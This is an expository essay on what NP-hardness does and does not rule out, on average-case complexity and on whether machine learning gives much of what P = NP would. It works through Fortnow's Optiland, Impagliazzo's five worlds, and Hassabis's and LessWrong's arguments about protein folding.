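# Whether machine learning is a practical route to solving NP-hard problems, and what speech recognition and protein structure prediction show

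## What NP-hardness says and what it leaves open

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows as the input gets longer. For one large group, the NP-hard problems, nobody has found an algorithm that is fast on every input, and most theorists believe that none exists. Routing, scheduling and checking chip designs all lead to such problems. Yet machine learning systems, which are fitted to examples instead of being given written rules, have done well at tasks that specialists used to call intractable, most often speech recognition and protein shape prediction. Part of the reason a trained system can seem to solve a problem with no known fast algorithm has nothing to do with learning. NP-hardness is a narrower property than the word "hard" suggests, and it does not rule out methods that are fast on many inputs.

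### P, NP and the travelling salesman

In complexity theory, a problem is an infinite family of questions of the same form, and an instance is one of those questions, about a particular formula or list of cities, for example. The class P consists of the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm answers correctly on every instance in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if it meets a weaker requirement, that every instance whose answer is yes has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time.

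The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula comes out true under some choice of true and false for its variables. In 3-SAT the formula is a string of clauses joined by "and", and each clause is three literals (variables or negated variables) joined by "or". Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, the official statement of the question for the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize, gives a small instance, here with the letters changed:

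$$(a \lor b \lor c) \land (\lnot a \lor b \lor \lnot c) \land (a \lor \lnot b \lor d) \land (\lnot a \lor \lnot c \lor \lnot d)$$

The formula is satisfied when $a$ and $b$ are true and $c$ and $d$ are false. The first and third clauses hold because $a$ is true, the second because $b$ is true, and the fourth because $c$ is false. Confirming this takes four checks, one per clause, and a formula twice as long would take about twice as many.

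To find such an assignment, someone with no idea where to look can try all $2^4 = 16$ combinations. Nine of them work here, so the search will probably find one quickly. If no assignment satisfies a formula, though, blind search has to try every combination before it can answer no, and each added variable doubles the number of combinations. Thirty variables give about a billion. A hundred give about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and a machine that tested a billion a second would need some 40 trillion years to try them all. Cleverer searches take fewer steps, but the number still grows exponentially. *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Williams, 2024), describes a method that starts from a random assignment, repeatedly picks a clause that fails, flips one of its variables at random, and starts afresh if nothing has worked after $3n$ flips, where $n$ is the number of variables.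 It needs on the order of $(4/3)^n$ fresh starts, which for a hundred variables is still about three trillion.

In the travelling salesman problem, the input is a set of cities with a distance for each pair, and the goal is to find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. Twenty cities already allow about $6 \times 10^{16}$ tours. In the yes-or-no version, the goal is to decide whether any tour has a total length of at most a given limit $k$. This version is in NP because anyone can quickly check a proposed tour by adding up its distances and comparing the total with $k$. For the original version, there is no known quick way to check that a proposed tour is the shortest.

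A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. The budget version of the travelling salesman problem is NP-complete, and the cheapest-tour version is NP-hard. Cook proved in 1971 that SAT and 3-SAT are NP-complete by translating any evidence-checking computation into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some evidence passes the check. Similar translations, called reductions, showed that other problems are NP-complete too. Richard Karp added 20 within a year, and the list now has many hundreds. Aaronson (2017) writes in the survey *P ?= NP* that the great majority of real-world NP problems not known to be in P have turned out to be NP-complete.

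### Every algorithm, some instances, growing size

Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, so hardness claims assume that they do. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, states that if P ≠ NP, every algorithm for an NP-hard problem gives a wrong answer on some inputs, takes more than polynomial time on some inputs, or both. More precisely, under the same assumption, for every algorithm $A$ and every polynomial $p$ there are infinitely many instances $x$ on which $A$ either errs or runs for more than $p(|x|)$ steps, where $|x|$ is the length of $x$. The number of such instances must be infinite because a programmer could fix any finite number of failures by storing the right answers in a table.

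"Every algorithm" includes neural networks running on a computer as well as hand-written programs. "Some instances" is the weak part of the claim because the bad instances may differ for each algorithm, and the claim does not establish how common they are or whether they occur in practice. Roughgarden compares this to a "Murphy's Law" model of data, in which an adversary picks the input after seeing the algorithm. He considers that a "rather paranoid" way to think about a problem, except in security applications.

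The third ingredient, growth without limit, matters just as much, as an extreme example from October 2026 shows. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was the conjecture that 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. An AI model at OpenAI refuted it, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with a refutation by a Claude model. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the consequences in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, which grows more slowly than any $2^{cn}$ but far faster than any polynomial, so P versus NP stays open. The result also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithms still take about $2^n$ steps for $n$ cities. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed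 refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own parameters that the new method simply tries every assignment on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That includes every formula that fits in a computer's memory, so the theorem provides no faster way to solve them.

### What the claim leaves open

A proof of NP-completeness used to count as a reason to give up on a problem. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post about teaching the subject, Fortnow now treats it as a starting point, because existing tools can often solve or closely approximate practical instances of satisfiability, the travelling salesman problem and others. Success on these practical instances does not contradict the theory.

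NP-hardness concerns how running time grows with input size, so it cannot by itself show that a problem is hard at a particular size. For inputs up to any fixed length, a table of all the answers would in principle be enough. Aaronson points out that an algorithm taking $1.0000001^n$ steps is exponential but, at any practical $n$, clearly preferable to a polynomial one taking $n^{1000}$. He adds that such algorithms are rare. Most of the problems in P that people care about have linear, quadratic or cubic algorithms, and most of those outside P take $c^n$ steps by every known method, with $c$ well above 1. Growth rate is therefore a decent but imperfect guide to practice.

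An application may also produce only a restricted family of instances. If every clause has two literals instead of three, the problem (2-SAT) is in P. Williams's notes give a randomized algorithm for the case in between, where only $t$ clauses have three literals and the rest are shorter. The algorithm removes one literal at random from each of the $t$ clauses and solves the 2-SAT formula that remains. A satisfying assignment still satisfies each shortened clause with probability at least $2/3$, so about $(3/2)^t$ repetitions are enough to find one if it exists. For $t = 20$, some 66,500 quick runs determine whether the formula is satisfiable, with about two chances in a billion of missing a solution. The same number of runs is enough for fifty variables or five thousand, so even a very large formula can be practical to solve if few of its clauses have three literals.

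Clustering, or sorting data points into coherent groups, is a less artificial case. Nearly every natural formulation of it is NP-hard, yet simple programs regularly return sensible groups. Roughgarden's review article *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* (2019) reports a partial explanation. For several standard versions of the problem, polynomial-time algorithms find the best grouping exactly if it remains the best however each distance is multiplied by its own factor between 1 and 2. Data with clear groups plausibly come close to meeting this condition, and few people have much use for clustering data without clear groups.

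Whether a fast method can guarantee a near-optimal solution to an NP-hard problem depends on the problem. A delivery firm may be satisfied with a route that costs 2% more than the cheapest, and the difficulty of finding the cheapest route does not by itself rule out a fast method for getting that close. But other theorems, which grew out of the PCP theorem, show that for many NP-hard problems no fast method can guarantee a near-optimal solution unless P = NP. One such problem is finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances in a network.

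*An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) reviews the known limits on how rarely a heuristic for an NP-hard problem can err. If a polynomial-time heuristic for such a problem erred on only polynomially many inputs of each length, P would equal NP. This still leaves room for very low error rates, because a polynomial number is a vanishing share of the $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits. By padding each meaningful instance with a long tail of useless symbols, one can build an NP-complete problem on which an obvious heuristic errs on only about $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ inputs of length $n$. At $n = 10{,}000$ that is $2^{100}$ errors among $2^{10000}$ inputs, a rate too low for random testing to detect in practice. The padded problem is contrived, but Hemaspaandra and Williams see no inconsistency in supposing that the familiar NP-complete problems have comparably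 thin sets of hard instances.

Counting errors treats all inputs alike, but in practice some kinds occur daily and others never. An instance distribution gives the probability of each instance in a given application, benchmark or collection of training data. Worst-case performance is the slowest or least accurate result over all instances of a given size, while average-case performance is the average result over instances drawn from a stated distribution. The two can differ greatly. The simplex method, a standard procedure for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, takes exponential time on contrived inputs but routinely solves real ones with millions of variables. A method that is fast on one distribution can also be slow on another. The SAT solvers that helped engineers validate parts of an Intel processor need exponential time on certain random formulas.

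Mean running time is an unreliable measure of average-case difficulty because it can depend too heavily on the machine. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, describe an algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps on every input of length $n$ except one, where it takes $2^n$. Its mean running time over uniformly random inputs is about $n^2$. On a machine that squares all running times, a change that ought to be harmless, the one bad input takes $2^{2n}$ steps, enough to make the mean exponential. Leonid Levin's definition avoids this by requiring slow inputs to be correspondingly rare. The probability of exceeding $T$ steps may be at most a polynomial in $n$ divided by $T^c$, for some constant $c > 0$. An average-case claim must also state its distribution. Under some distributions, doing well on average implies doing well in the worst case, so "easy on average under every distribution"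 would amount to P = NP.

Even if P ≠ NP, every NP problem could still be easy on the distributions people can generate. Russell Impagliazzo named this possibility Heuristica in his 1995 catalogue of five possible worlds. Nobody has ruled it out, and Cook grants that it would bring most of the benefits of P = NP. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 theorem by Shuichi Hirahara as the major advance. Hirahara proved that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a class that contains NP, is easy on average, then they all have worst-case algorithms running in time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, which is only slightly better than exponential.

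### Training, testing and three senses of "solving"

Training is a way to exploit an instance distribution without having to describe it. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most commonly, developers collect examples, each an input paired with the right answer, and run a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's errors on those examples. They then freeze the parameters and test the network on fresh examples from the same source. The test examples must be fresh because a network can have more parameters than training examples, and could in effect memorise the examples it was trained on. Roughgarden calls it a mystery that such networks often still do well on new data. He calls it a second mystery that simple step-by-step methods often succeed at the fitting, which is an optimisation problem of a kind that researchers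 had considered intractable.

A test gives the same kind of assurance as an opinion poll. Suppose a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 test instances drawn independently from some source. If its true failure rate on that source were above 0.03%, it would get through the test without a mistake less than one time in twenty, so the developers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. They cannot conclude anything about a particular instance, and the figure no longer applies if the instances start coming from somewhere else, with longer formulas or a different city's roads. A polynomial-time algorithm that has been proven correct has neither limitation. NP-hardness does not rule out a failure rate of 0.03% on one source.

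Whether such a network has "solved" the problem depends on which of three meanings of the word is used. In the strictest sense, solving means giving an exact answer with proof. A satisfying assignment is its own proof, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" needs an argument, so a network that outputs only that word does not meet this standard even if it is right 99 times in 100. Aaronson gives a formula that amounts to four conditions on three variables: at least one is true, at least one is false, $x = y$, and $y = z$. The last two make all three variables equal, so the first two cannot both hold, which completes the refutation. Most refutations are much longer, and theorists conjecture that in any proof system some unsatisfiable formulas have no short refutation.

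In a looser sense, solving a problem means usually finding a good answer, such as a tour within a few per cent of the cheapest on most of the maps a firm deals with. Success is then measured statistically over a distribution of instances, and nobody expects each tour to come with a proof of its quality.

Another goal is to correctly predict something measurable, such as the words a speaker said or the shape a protein takes in a laboratory sample. Researchers check the prediction against a transcript or an experiment, and they need no formula to do so. They may have modelled the task as a search for the answer that gives some formula its lowest value, and that search may well be NP-hard. But a system can predict the measurement correctly without doing the search, and even a perfect search can return the wrong shape if the formula models the molecule poorly.

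## The view that machine learning gives much of what P = NP would give

Lance Fortnow's case starts from the idea that people may not care how a program gets an answer. A biologist who wants to know a protein's shape, for example, may not care whether the program searched for it or predicted it some other way. Fortnow lists what people would gain if P equalled NP, and then looks at how much of it they already have.

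The list comes from Fortnow's survey *The Status of the P Versus NP Problem* (2009), which assumes both that P = NP and that the algorithms are fast, since a polynomial algorithm can still be too slow to use. Transport firms could then schedule everything optimally, and factories would waste less. A computer could find any proof of reasonable length, such as one under 100 pages. Learning would become easy because "we simply find the smallest program consistent with the data", and near-perfect vision, language comprehension and translation would follow. Public-key cryptography would become impossible. Fortnow thought this loss was small compared with the gains, but he told readers not to get their hopes up.

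Several of the advances Fortnow had predicted would follow from P = NP arrived without a proof that P = NP. In a 2020 Computational Complexity post, he compared his old predictions with phones that recognise their owner's face, answer spoken questions and translate between languages. The same techniques had done little to break cryptography, and he called this happy combination Optiland. He made the full case in *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (2022), arguing that advances in machine learning, optimisation and hardware were bringing progress on problems long thought impossible, "from voice recognition to protein folding", while cryptographic protocols mostly stayed secure.

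Fortnow's examples come from two technologies, designed solvers and machine learning. The successes on NP-complete problems themselves come mainly from designed solvers, which are search programs built on explicit algorithms. These successes include finding the shortest walk through 49,687 UK pubs and solving practical satisfiability problems with tens of thousands of variables. The machine-learning successes involve faces, speech, translation, text written by the language model GPT-3, and protein shapes. Fortnow doesn't show that any of these learning systems solves instances of an NP-complete problem. Their connection to P = NP is his older claim that a fast algorithm for NP would make learning easy, so the machine-learning half of his case depends heavily on the strength of that argument.

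### Why P = NP would make learning easy

Suppose someone has a set of examples, each an input with its right answer, and asks whether some circuit with at most $s$ gates gets them all right. This question is in NP because anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it on every example. With a fast algorithm for NP problems, one could lower $s$ until the answer became no, and so find the smallest circuit that fits the data.

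The procedure needs no knowledge of the subject. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo (1995) gives the example of English grammar, which a computer could learn from enough correct and incorrect sentences without anyone teaching it any rules. The only assumption is that people use some simple algorithm to parse sentences. He was less hopeful about neural networks. He wrote that using one implicitly assumes that a circuit with a small fixed number of layers can do the task, which is a much stronger assumption and "not always reasonable".

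Why should the smallest circuit that fits the old examples be right about new ones? The usual answer, Occam's razor, has a precise version. Let $H$ be the set of candidate programs, $\varepsilon$ the error rate one is willing to accept, and $\delta$ the accepted risk of an unlucky sample. Take a bad program, one that errs on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs from some source. The chance that it nevertheless gets $m$ independent examples right is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are no more than $|H|$ bad programs, so the chance that even one of them fits all the examples is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Requiring this to be no more than $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

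$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With that many examples, the probability is at least $1-\delta$ that every program in $H$ that fits them all is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new inputs from the same source.

There are $2^{1000}$ programs that are 1,000 bits long, which is about the length of 125 characters of text. The natural logarithm of that number is about 693.1. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$ the second logarithm is about 4.6, so the bound is $100 \times 697.7$, or about 69,800 examples. The bound is this small because it depends only on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so each extra bit of program length adds about 69 examples. A short program that fits a lot of data is therefore unlikely to fit by luck.

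Blumer and colleagues (1987) showed in *Occam's razor* that any polynomial-time method that always finds a nearly minimal hypothesis consistent with the observations yields an efficient learning algorithm. But finding the shortest consistent hypothesis is often computationally hard, as Kearns and Vazirani note in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*. P = NP would remove that obstacle, though it could not create a short rule where none exists, or help with inputs from a different source than the observations.

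### What trained networks do instead

Fortnow's central claim in the 2022 article is that machine learning "can approximate this approach, which led to its surprising power". But he adds that a neural network is unlikely to be the smallest circuit that fits the data, because its designers fix the structure in advance, often with millions of weights or more, and training changes only the weights.

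The qualification is larger than it looks. A network with a billion bits of weights is small by current standards: 62.5 million weights of 16 bits each. The same bound, with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, now asks for about 69.3 billion examples. With only a million examples it would guarantee an error rate below 69,300 per cent, which is no guarantee at all. By Fortnow's figures, GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 410 billion tokens, or pieces of words. At 16 bits a weight the bound would ask for some 194 trillion examples, more than 400 times as many as there were tokens. (Strictly it doesn't apply to GPT-3 at all, since no model predicts every next word correctly.)

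Large networks may still succeed on new data, because the bound gives a number of examples that is enough, and learning may succeed with far fewer. But counting bits can't explain why it does. Training might tend to settle on weights that have a much shorter description in some language fixed beforehand. An Occam argument could then use the length of that description instead of the number of weights. Fortnow's word "approximate" is justified only if something like this is true, and he offers no direct evidence that it is.

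Finding a neural network's weights can also be NP-hard, even when the network is very small. Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), considered a network with $n$ inputs, each 0 or 1, which feed two hidden nodes, and these feed one output node. Each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs $+1$ or $-1$ depending on whether the sum passes a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide, given a list of examples, whether any weights and thresholds make the network right on all of them.

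The proof translates an older NP-complete problem, set splitting, into training data. Set splitting starts with some objects and a list of groups, and the task is to divide the objects into two parts so that no group lies wholly within one part. With objects 1, 2 and 3 and groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, one solution is to put 2 on its own. Blum and Rivest turn each object into a negative example with a single 1 (100, 010 and 001) and each group into a positive example with a 1 for every member (110 and 011). They also make 000 a positive example. Each hidden node acts as a flat cut through the space of inputs. In the main case, all the positive examples must lie on the same side of both cuts as 000, while at least one cut must separate each negative example from 000. The objects that the first cut separates from 000 form one part, and the remaining objects form the other. If a whole group fell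 into one part, a single cut would separate all its members from 000, and simple addition shows that it would also separate the group's positive example, which is not allowed. Finding weights that fit the examples therefore amounts to splitting the sets. Six extra examples, using three extra inputs, rule out other ways for the output node to combine the cuts.

This is a worst-case theorem, and Blum and Rivest point to a way around it. They also proved hardness for a variant in which the output node computes whether the two hidden nodes disagree. But a single threshold node can correctly classify any data that this variant can if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs, which means 4,950 extra inputs for an original hundred. Linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from requiring a particular small network, and it can disappear when the designer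 allows a less restricted one.

In practice, designers give networks more nodes than they strictly need. Gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting the weights, fits most large networks to their training data, which was Roughgarden's second mystery. With enough hidden nodes, it is trivial to decide whether a fit exists. If the network has one hidden node for each positive example, some choice of weights always fits, because each node can be set to respond only to its own example. Finding one of many fits is a different task from finding the only fit in a small network, or finding the smallest circuit that fits.

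The success of gradient descent answers one objection to Fortnow, that the hardness of training would stop networks from learning anything useful. But it is not evidence that training can quickly do the search that P = NP would make fast. Even P = NP might not be enough to make training fast when the weights can be any real numbers. Abrahamsen and colleagues showed in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* that deciding whether such weights can bring the total error below a given threshold is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Theorists widely expect that problem to lie outside NP. If the weights have a fixed, modest number of bits, the training problem is in NP, because one can check proposed weights by running the network and adding up its errors.

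Fortnow's later paper, *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (2026), gives a different account, which relies less on smallness. It treats a trained model as an efficient procedure for giving the probability of each possible next symbol, with the weights as information supplied in advance. Such a model doesn't have to settle on one answer, and it can treat whatever it cannot work out as chance. The main theorem concerns a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Any efficient model that fits the generator's output at least as well as coin-flipping does must be almost identical to coin-flipping. If the seed has 256 bits and the output a million, the output contains at most 256 bits of real randomness, yet the best efficient model treats practically all of it as random. A fast algorithm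 for NP could recover a suitable seed from the early part of the string and predict the rest. On this account, machine learning copes with complexity partly by forgoing the searches that P = NP would make possible.

### Five worlds, and one that does not fit

Optiland is a response to Impagliazzo's five possible worlds, which he described through a feud between the young Gauss and his teacher, Professor Grouse. Grouse wants to humiliate Gauss by setting a problem he cannot solve and then showing the class the answer.

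- In Algorithmica, P = NP or something close to it holds. Grouse has no chance, because Gauss can find any answer that the class could check.
- In Heuristica, hard instances exist, but finding them is itself hard. Grouse might need a week to come up with a problem that takes Gauss more than a day.
- In Pessiland, Grouse can easily produce problems that defeat Gauss, but he can't solve them either. Impagliazzo thought this the worst of the five, since hardness gets in everyone's way and cryptographers cannot use it.
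- In Minicrypt there are one-way functions, easy to compute and hard to reverse. Grouse picks a secret number, applies the function, and asks Gauss for a number that gives the same result.
- In Cryptomania, public-key cryptography works too. Grouse and a favourite pupil can talk openly in front of Gauss and still settle on a problem whose answer only the two of them know.

Impagliazzo judged Cryptomania the closest to the real world, and Fortnow reports that most theorists agree. Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, so it cannot exist in a world where NP problems are easy on average. Optiland, a play on the name Pessiland, combines the practical benefits of Algorithmica with the secrecy of Cryptomania.

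Fortnow at first described this as living in Heuristica and Cryptomania at once, but he withdrew that description in a Computational Complexity post (2024). Heuristica requires NP problems to be easy on average under every distribution that an efficient program can sample, including distributions of encrypted messages. Impagliazzo's scheme has no name for a world where only the instances that come up in practice can be solved. Fortnow suggested "Practica" and asked how one might define it, but wrote, "I don't even know the right questions."

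Unless someone specifies in advance which instances count as practical, almost any failure can be dismissed as an instance that nobody needs. One reader of the post described how this happens with SAT. It is easy to write small formulas that solvers fail on, but engineers avoid encoding their problems that way, so the solvers' programmers have no reason to improve performance on such formulas. People therefore create some of the match between methods and practical problems. The benefits to engineers are still real, but they are poor evidence about NP problems in general.

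### The limits of 2022 and the reassessment of 2026

Fortnow acknowledged the limits of machine learning in his 2022 article. Neural networks seemed unable to learn arithmetic such as multiplying large numbers. AI was also a long way from his "dream task", which was to take one of his own papers, fill in the details of the informal proofs and verify them. Systems could fail on inputs unlike their training data, such as faces of a race underrepresented in that data or a stop sign with a few altered pixels. Machine learning had also made little progress against cryptography, where people choose instances because they are hard. He concluded that machine learning would give "a taste of P = NP" but never substitute for it.

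Fortnow returned to this passage less than five years later in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, a Computational Complexity post dated 4 November 2026. He wrote that AI models now find the proofs themselves, which he had failed to imagine. An old joke held that whoever proved P = NP would collect all seven of the Clay Institute's million-dollar prizes, by using the algorithm to find the other six proofs. By the time of the post, a computer had produced a formal proof for one of those six, the Navier–Stokes problem, while P versus NP was still open. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed the same month. Mathematics now supports Fortnow's view better than anything else on the 2009 list, because a machine can check a formal proof and searching for one of bounded length is an NP problem.

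Arithmetic is no longer much of a practical obstacle because networks, though still bad at multiplying large numbers unaided, as Fortnow notes, can write and run a program that multiplies. He did not revisit the trouble with unfamiliar inputs in the November post. He said that the world is running out of real problems that still need P = NP, and asked what it would let anyone do, besides break codes, that other means do not already allow. He also predicted that the algorithm behind the ETH refutation will never beat the standard SAT solvers.

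A month later, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he gave part of an answer. He wrote that a practical algorithm for NP would "optimize everything" and speed up work on curing diseases, without the worry that language models might turn on people, and that AI was delivering only some of this. He would still like P to equal NP but still believes it does not.

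### From similar benefits to similar power

Fortnow mostly claims that machine learning brings benefits similar to those of P = NP, and his phrase "never substitute" is hard to misread. But he also wrote in 2022 of advances that "bring us closer to a world in which P = NP", and a reader could easily conclude from this that machine learning must have something like the power of a fast algorithm for NP.

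His own example of board games shows that practical benefits don't measure computational power. On boards of arbitrary size, deciding who wins at chess or go is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE contains NP and is probably larger, so P = NP alone might not yield perfect play. Yet AlphaZero, which learned to play starting from only the rules, became far stronger than any human player. Judged by benefits, AlphaZero would have to be more powerful than an algorithm for NP, but it only has to play better than its opponents on a board of one size. Meanwhile, neural networks struggled to learn multiplication, which the method taught in school does in polynomial time.

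A puzzle that Fortnow leaves open at the end of his 2026 paper shows more sharply how machine learning differs from what P = NP would give. Suppose we fix a secret 128-bit key for a cipher such as AES and collect pairs of encrypted and original blocks. A short rule, made up of the decryption program and the key, recovers every original perfectly, and a very small model can hold it. There are $2^{128}$ possible keys, so by the Occam bound about 9,300 pairs are enough for an error of at most one per cent, with a one per cent risk of failure. A fast algorithm for NP would find the key, but if the cipher is secure, no efficient training method can, because finding the key would break the cipher. The learner that Fortnow imagined in 2009 succeeds wherever a short rule exists, while trained networks succeed on some of those tasks and, if cryptography is possible, must fail on others.

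He already allows codes as an exception. Impagliazzo gives a reason to expect others, even in Heuristica. In Heuristica, unlike in Algorithmica, the time it takes to solve a problem may depend on how long it took to think up. If solving takes twice as long as thinking up the problem, a problem that took time $T$ to think up takes $2T$ to solve. If its solution suggests a second problem, that one took $3T$ to reach and takes $6T$ to solve, so a third takes $9T$ to reach. After ten rounds the total is about 59,000 times $T$.

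Chip designers face a layered problem of this kind when they want the smallest circuit for a given function. If P = NP, they could first build a fast test of whether a circuit computes the function, then search for the smallest circuit that passes. A test that works on most circuits isn't good enough, because it may fail on the smallest ones, which are unusual. Guaranteed minimal circuits are therefore one possible answer to the question Fortnow asked in November, though a manufacturer satisfied with a nearly minimal chip might not pay much for the guarantee.

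Lipton and Regan's *Make A Trillion Dollars* (2021), a reply to Fortnow's article, points out that a practical method for a good fraction of hard instances could be worth a fortune without settling P versus NP. In December 2026, Fortnow drew the same distinction between the formal question and the informal one, saying that P ≠ NP could coexist with SAT solvers and neural networks that work well on the problems people care about. He believes P ≠ NP because a fast algorithm would have to find a needle in a mostly unstructured search space. He had written in 2022 that problems from applications or from nature tend not to be the hardest cases.

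## The view that natural problems are learnable because nature already solves them

Demis Hassabis co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) proposed that any pattern nature generates or contains "can be efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm", meaning one that runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one. This is a much bolder claim than Fortnow's remark that nature's problems tend not to be the hardest cases. If Hassabis is right, scientists can mostly ignore worst cases, because the instances they meet come from nature and a machine can learn them.

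### Computing in advance, searching later

Hassabis starts with the number of possibilities to search. Go has about $10^{170}$ possible positions, and a typical protein has about $10^{300}$ possible shapes. A computer that tried a trillion shapes a second would need $10^{288}$ seconds to try them all, and the universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. Yet proteins fold within milliseconds. This contrast is called Levinthal's paradox, and Hassabis infers from it that something in the protein's energy landscape guides the folding. An energy landscape gives each possible shape an energy, much as a map gives each place a height, and a molecule tends to move toward lower energy.

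Hassabis says a program can exploit such guidance in two stages. First, a model, usually a neural network, learns from data or simulations which moves or shapes are plausible, which takes a great deal of computing. Then, for each new instance, the program searches only among plausible candidates and scores them by some objective, such as the chance of winning. He says this second stage can run in polynomial time.

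Levinthal's paradox doesn't show that protein folding was ever hard in the complexity theorist's sense. A vast number of candidates rules out blind search, but easy problems can have vast numbers of candidates too. For example, there are also about $10^{300}$ ways to order a list of 167 names, and any computer can alphabetize them in an instant.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, from July 2025, Hassabis gives his fullest explanation of why natural patterns should have structure that a network can learn. He calls the idea "survival of the stablest". Evolution selects living things, weathering shapes mountains, and the planets we see are the ones whose orbits have lasted. Whatever survives such pressure is not random, so there should be some regularity to find. Hassabis suggests that this regularity is a "lower dimensional manifold", meaning that a few numbers are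 enough to describe the states that occur, out of the many possible ones.

He concedes that the idea may fail for man-made or abstract problems such as factoring large numbers, where there may be no pattern to learn. This exception keeps the conjecture compatible with cryptography, but it also means the conjecture does not cover much of what people want from P = NP, such as better timetables, chip designs and delivery routes, which are also man-made.

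Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), an interview in the journal *Daedalus*, makes the claim more cautiously, replacing "any pattern" with "most natural systems" and putting "maybe" in front. Hassabis says that with enough computing in advance, which people do not normally take into account, AlphaGo and AlphaFold can "seemingly" answer some very complex questions "approximately optimally" in polynomial time. He also says he suspects that P ≠ NP.

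DeepMind's successes are a biased sample of natural problems. In the same interview, Hassabis says he looks for problems with a huge space of combinations, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or a good simulator. Machine learning is more likely to work on these problems than on natural problems in general. The successes are therefore good evidence that many natural patterns are learnable, but much weaker evidence that all, or even most, are.

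### What evolution's success with proteins implies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, held a related view of proteins long before AlphaFold. He says he was predicting as early as 2008 that a superintelligent system would solve protein folding, while others doubted that anyone could know it was solvable. People defending his view on the forum LessWrong argue that proteins fold reliably and evolution has repeatedly improved them through small mutations, so the space it searches must be fairly regular.

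A secure hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that changing one letter gives an unrelated output. If protein folding worked that way, every mutation would produce an entirely new shape, and evolution could not improve proteins in small steps.

Yudkowsky went further and argued that nothing that has physically happened on Earth, including protein folding, can have been NP-hard. Other forum members objected that this misuses the term, which applies to infinite families of questions, not single events. They added that evolution could in principle have solved some hard instances by something close to exhaustive search, which needs a lot of time but no new physics.

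One participant set out the possibilities. Finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in simplified models of folding, and real proteins fold fast, so at least one of these must hold:

- Nature can solve NP-hard problems quickly.
- Real folding is not NP-hard, and the models misdescribe it.
- Nature only approximates, with a process that works for some proteins and fails for others.

A commenter with a doctorate in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, chose the last. Most random chains of amino acids never settle into a repeatable shape, and evolution has gradually selected the rare ones that do. Even those sometimes misfold. Cells contain molecules called chaperones that help proteins fold, and some chaperones tag misfolded proteins for destruction.

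The formal problem is to find the lowest-energy shape of any given sequence, and it can be NP-hard even if no molecule ever solves it. For a natural protein, the shape the molecule reaches may well be the lowest-energy one, because selection favoured sequences that reach it easily. In that case nature has solved an easy instance exactly, so "approximates" is not quite the right word. This fits the third option's claim that the process works only for some proteins, and it also explains why the second option is tempting to anyone who looks only at natural proteins.

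The LessWrong user milanrosko later argued that evolution's success at a problem doesn't show that the problem is learnable. Evolution had billions of years and an astronomical number of organisms working in parallel, and nobody has shown that its search stays within any polynomial bound. Its success therefore shows that stable proteins exist, but not how long an algorithm needs to predict the shape of an arbitrary sequence. Evolution also kept only a tiny, regular subset of the possible sequences, with a few thousand families of shapes and many reused parts. On this account, AlphaFold succeeded because its domain was narrow and well sampled, and because its trained weights store a lot of information about that domain. Milanrosko accepts that the success was predictable but disputes Yudkowsky's reason.

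Nothing follows about all sequences, but the hash comparison still holds in a narrower form, for natural proteins and their near neighbours. If similar sequences have similar shapes, a learner can use solved examples to predict the shapes of similar proteins. Even if protein families had nothing in common, there are only a few thousand of them, compared with the roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined before AlphaFold.

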